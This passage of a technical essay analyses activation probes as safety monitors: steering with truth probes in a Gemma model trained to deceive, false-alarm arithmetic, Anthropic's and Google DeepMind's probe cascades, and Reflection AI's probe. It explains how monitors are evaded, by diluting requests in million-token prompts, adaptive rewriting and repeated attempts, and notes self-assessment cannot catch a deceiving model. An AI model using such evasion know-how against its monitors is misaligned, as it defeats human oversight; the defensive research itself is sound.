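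*The Truth Was Never Gone* contains an even sharper contrast between detecting and steering. In its game, a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected the secret value perfectly. But when Jayabahu added this probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to deceive, he compared this direction with that of a probe trained only on conversations with allies, which is much worse at detecting the truth. In conversations with rivals where the secret value was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the better probe's direction and from 16% to 93% with the worse probe's, depending on how strongly he added it.

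Even the large effect is not evidence that the model used the truth. When the secret value is 1, pushing the model towards answering "1" looks the same as pushing it towards honesty, and Jayabahu notes that adding the same vector in every conversation cannot distinguish the two. A direction that made the model more honest would also increase truthful answers when the value is 0, but the good detector's direction made none of those answers truthful.

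Directions that transfer well may also be poor for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that steering a model along most directions specific to one kind of truthfulness made it favour correct answers more, while steering along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. The paper suggests using general directions for monitoring and specific ones for changing behaviour.

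A successful steering experiment is thus evidence that later layers respond to the direction, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. It does not establish that the direction represents truth or harm to those layers, because a direction that tracks likelihood or a preference for one word can produce the same change. A failed experiment is only weak evidence that the probe is a poor detector. The probe in Jayabahu's game ranked every conversation correctly, but steering with it barely changed the model's behavior.

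## Probes in deployed systems and under attack

A probe that is useless for steering can still serve as a monitor, but it must raise very few false alarms, because nearly all the prompts that a public service receives are harmless. Suppose that a service receives a million prompts, that 1 in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and that a probe catches 79.7% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, the average for Llorente-Saguer's best method on plain harmful requests. The probe would catch 797 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless prompts.

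| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 797 | 203 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The probe raises 10,787 alarms, of which only 797, or about 7%, are right. If π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When jailbreaks are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate than on the share of jailbreaks caught. Catching every jailbreak would raise the share of correct alarms only from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.08% would raise it to about half.

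False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. At 1% per check, the chance would be just under 10%. Checks within one conversation are not independent, so the true chance is probably lower. But a threshold set on single prompts may still cause far too many false alarms in a system that stops a conversation at the first alarm.

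Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and at least 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Even then, the threshold may not carry over to new data. In one of Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%.

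If a service refused every prompt that the probe in the table flagged, it would refuse about 12 harmless prompts for each jailbreak it stopped. Developers therefore use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which flagged prompts go to a slower, more accurate classifier. If the second classifier confirms 95% of the jailbreaks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless prompts, about 757 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 88% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second classifier processes only about 1% of the traffic.

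The 1% is optimistic, because harmless prompts that a probe misclassifies may also be hard for the second classifier. A cascade also can't catch the 203 jailbreaks that the probe missed. The developer can lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer, which mainly adds computation instead of refusals.

### Anthropic's linear probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's previous system checked prompts and replies separately, so attackers could beat it by making each look harmless on its own. Judging them together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

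The first stage of the new system is a linear probe that scores every token of the prompt and the reply as the model processes them. It doesn't depend on the last token of the prompt, where a disguised request can look harmless. The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector xₜ and computes zₜ = w · xₜ + b. During training, it averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

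z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores 20 and the other 15 score −2 each, the average is about −0.6, below a threshold of 0. Sixteen tokens that score 1 each average 1 and would trigger an alarm. Averaging thus reduces false alarms from isolated words. Such words made Doda's any-token rule flag every safe prompt in XSTest. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

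Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one might turn harmful later. An ordinary loss function would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening, although the opening is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

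where the sum covers all the scored positions s in the exchange. If three positions have average scores of −4, 0 and 4, they get 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, provided that it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the highest score, so training pushes down the score most likely to cause a false alarm.

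Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) who had not contributed training data. The thresholds allowed refusals in 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Windows much longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse again. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from all layers, and consistently more succeeded when it used fewer layers.

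The full probe did better than a very small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, and nearly as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is the familiar weakness on hard benign prompts.

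Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Comparing a probe with language-model classifiers is a much harder test than comparing it with a word counter, but the gain may only mean that two quite different classifiers trained on the same data make somewhat different mistakes.

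In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The system classified those exchanges using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic ran the system in the background on production traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares it with three earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Share of production traffic refused |
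|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the linear probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold cut in compute relative to the second system, which uses the most of the four. The cut is about 29-fold relative to the first system and 8-fold relative to the cascade without a probe. The 8-fold figure is the best estimate of the probe's own contribution, though other changes may account for part of it.

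The probe does not seem to have reduced refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but both systems in the middle rows were already below 0.05% without a probe. These systems guarded different models at different times, so the small differences between them may not be meaningful.

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. These include correct flags, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate also shows that the base rate in the earlier example is too high for weapons-related attacks. If a million queries contained 1,000 such attacks, a system with 500 flags would miss at least half of them.

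### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, and the probes used activations from one layer in the middle of the model.

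Very long prompts caused the most striking failure. The researchers placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks, compared with 13.69% of short attacks.

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal from a short request. If a 100-token request scores 10 per token and 900 tokens of code score −2 each, the average is −0.8. In a 900,000-token prompt, the request would be about 0.01% of the text and would hardly affect the average.

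Taking the maximum avoids dilution but gives every one of those tokens a chance to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises, including attention pooling, with its learned weights for each token. MultiMax uses several learned scoring rules, takes the highest-scoring token under each one and adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Here vₕ is the scoring rule h, and yₜ is the activation of token t after a small neural network transforms it. The researchers selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Neither MultiMax nor the selected design is a linear probe, because both use the small neural network.

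| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
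| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The selected probe missed few long attacks and raised few false alarms on long harmless prompts, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

These results may understate how well linear probes can work. On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression had 0.94. They attribute the difference to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings wouldn't prevent dilution, but they might narrow the other gaps. They also didn't test linear probes that use every layer, which worked best for Anthropic.

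The last column of the table combines the error rates on nine test sets:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One percentage point of ordinary false alarms therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This may sound lenient towards attackers, but it isn't when attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack, these weights would treat one missed attack as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm.

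The published error figures don't match the stated weights. They fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, which reproduces the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A weight of 5 would give about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, so Flash would still have the lower error, by a wider margin. Under either weighting, the weighted error is a poor measure of how many attacks get through. The probe with a weighted error of 2.64% missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation gradually becomes harmful.

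Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google DeepMind's uses two thresholds. It accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to a language model only when the score falls in between. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a version that had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini, but all these error rates come from test sets, not production traffic.

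*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, the Iris Cyber Probe, which the AI developer Reflection AI built for its model Beam. At each token, a small recurrent network updates a summary of the conversation so far, and the probe's score depends on that summary. The researchers also split each conversation into individual requests, actions and explanations and labelled each one. These finer labels address the same problem as Anthropic's weighted loss, which the researchers also adapted for their training.

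The Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that monitored the text. The threshold allowed alarms on up to 5% of harmless conversations in the validation set. That rate would be far too high for automatic refusals, but the conversations were deliberately difficult, and the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. The comparison with a text monitor doesn't measure how much the memory improves on a linear probe.

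### Attackers who adapt

All these error rates come from fixed sets of prompts, but a real attacker can change a prompt until it works. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked none of the prompts from an automated attack designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack had moved the prompts' scores into the range the probe gives to harmless prompts.

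A separate classifier based on a language model did much better in that study, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. However, a second type of attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search budget, so a defence's measured robustness depends partly on the attack used to test it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combined defences let through more attacks than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. If two defences each let through 10% of attacks and failed independently, together they would let through 1%. Estimates made this way were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. This also matters for cascades, because a prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the second classifier.

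Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. In one test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request in a less obvious form. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a classifier, missed 21%. The researchers call this test "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version Gemini 2.5 Pro made only one attempt per request and got no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts failed might do better.

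Even a small miss rate is dangerous when an attacker can try repeatedly. The selected probe missed 2.4% of prompts made with published jailbreak methods. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of getting past the probe, an attacker would have a 91% chance of getting past it at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attack that gets past the probe still fails if the model refuses. But a service that lets one person try hundreds of times needs some further defence, such as suspending accounts that trigger many alarms.

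Anthropic's red-teaming is the best evidence on how a system with a linear probe performs against attackers who adapt. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, and Anthropic offered payments of up to $35,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions in a weapons-related set, but no one found one. After 30 hours, one participant found a strategy that Cunningham and colleagues classed as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning that it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

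This result is impressive for the whole system, but it is little evidence of whether adding the probe made the system more robust. Red-teamers had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. At that rate, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. The evidence is consistent with a system that is about as robust as the previous one and uses much less compute.

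Failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. No participant in the bounty programme found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software can create effective jailbreaks even if the classifiers are perfect.

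Alfano and colleagues report that the Iris probe would have reduced the success rate of a set of adaptive attacks on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%. They replayed recorded attacks, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. They also counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point before the reply ended, even though a user of a live service might have read something harmful by then. The 0.56% is therefore probably a lower bound on the success rate of determined attackers.

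### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic has also introduced a method in which Claude, rather than a probe, assesses each conversation right after responding (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, October 2026). The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

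This adds little computation, though still far more than a linear probe does. As with a probe, the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so only the instruction and a few words of output require new computation. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the extra computation is less than 2%.

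At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% and the 79.7% for Llorente-Saguer's probes measure different things. Llorente-Saguer's labels came from the datasets, while those for self-assessment came from the stronger classifier, a language model with detailed instructions. If that classifier missed a harmful conversation, flagging it would count as a false positive for self-assessment, and failing to flag it wouldn't count as a miss.

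The same base-rate problem applies here, since a 1% false positive rate would still produce far more false alarms than correct ones if 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful. Anthropic can tolerate these false alarms because the assessments don't directly block anyone. 凤凰网 reports that the assessments run in the background and that Anthropic groups the flags by organization each day, passing accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. Combining flags greatly reduces the number of harmless accounts singled out. If false alarms were independent, an account with 100 harmless conversations would get one on average, but only about one such account in 300 would get five or more. However, a security researcher's false alarms would tend to cluster, so some harmless accounts would still be flagged repeatedly.

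Running self-assessment in the background also denies attackers feedback. 凤凰网 reports that when self-assessment was tested as a real-time block, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it, because an attacker who sees a refusal can keep changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed. Self-assessment complements a real-time probe, which can stop a harmful reply before the model finishes it.

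Self-assessment relies more than a probe does on the model to report honestly and follow the added instruction. Trusting the model to do this is reasonable when the user is the threat, but not when the aim is to catch a model that deceives its users.

### Truthfulness probes in production

The systems that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI describe are all built to detect misuse, and none checks whether the model's answers are true. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on TruthfulQA, but only offline, on the open model Gemma-2 9B. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the best of the more complicated designs and 0.79 for the linear probe with the poorly suited training settings.

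These scores are close to Aiersilan's, and the wording of the answers could again account for part of them. The more elaborate designs gained much less here than on long prompts about cyberattacks, which makes sense because TruthfulQA's answers are short, so a probe doesn't have to detect a false statement among hundreds of thousands of other tokens.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes on live traffic. The probes detect properties such as deception, harmful intent and toxicity while a model generates text. A probe can either check each token before the model continues, and stop the reply if necessary, or run alongside the model without delaying it. The paper does not describe a truthfulness probe that a developer has deployed.

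False alarms would be a harder problem for a truthfulness probe than for a misuse monitor, which makes one decision about an exchange, because a long answer may contain dozens of claims to check. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of entirely correct answers with 20 claims.
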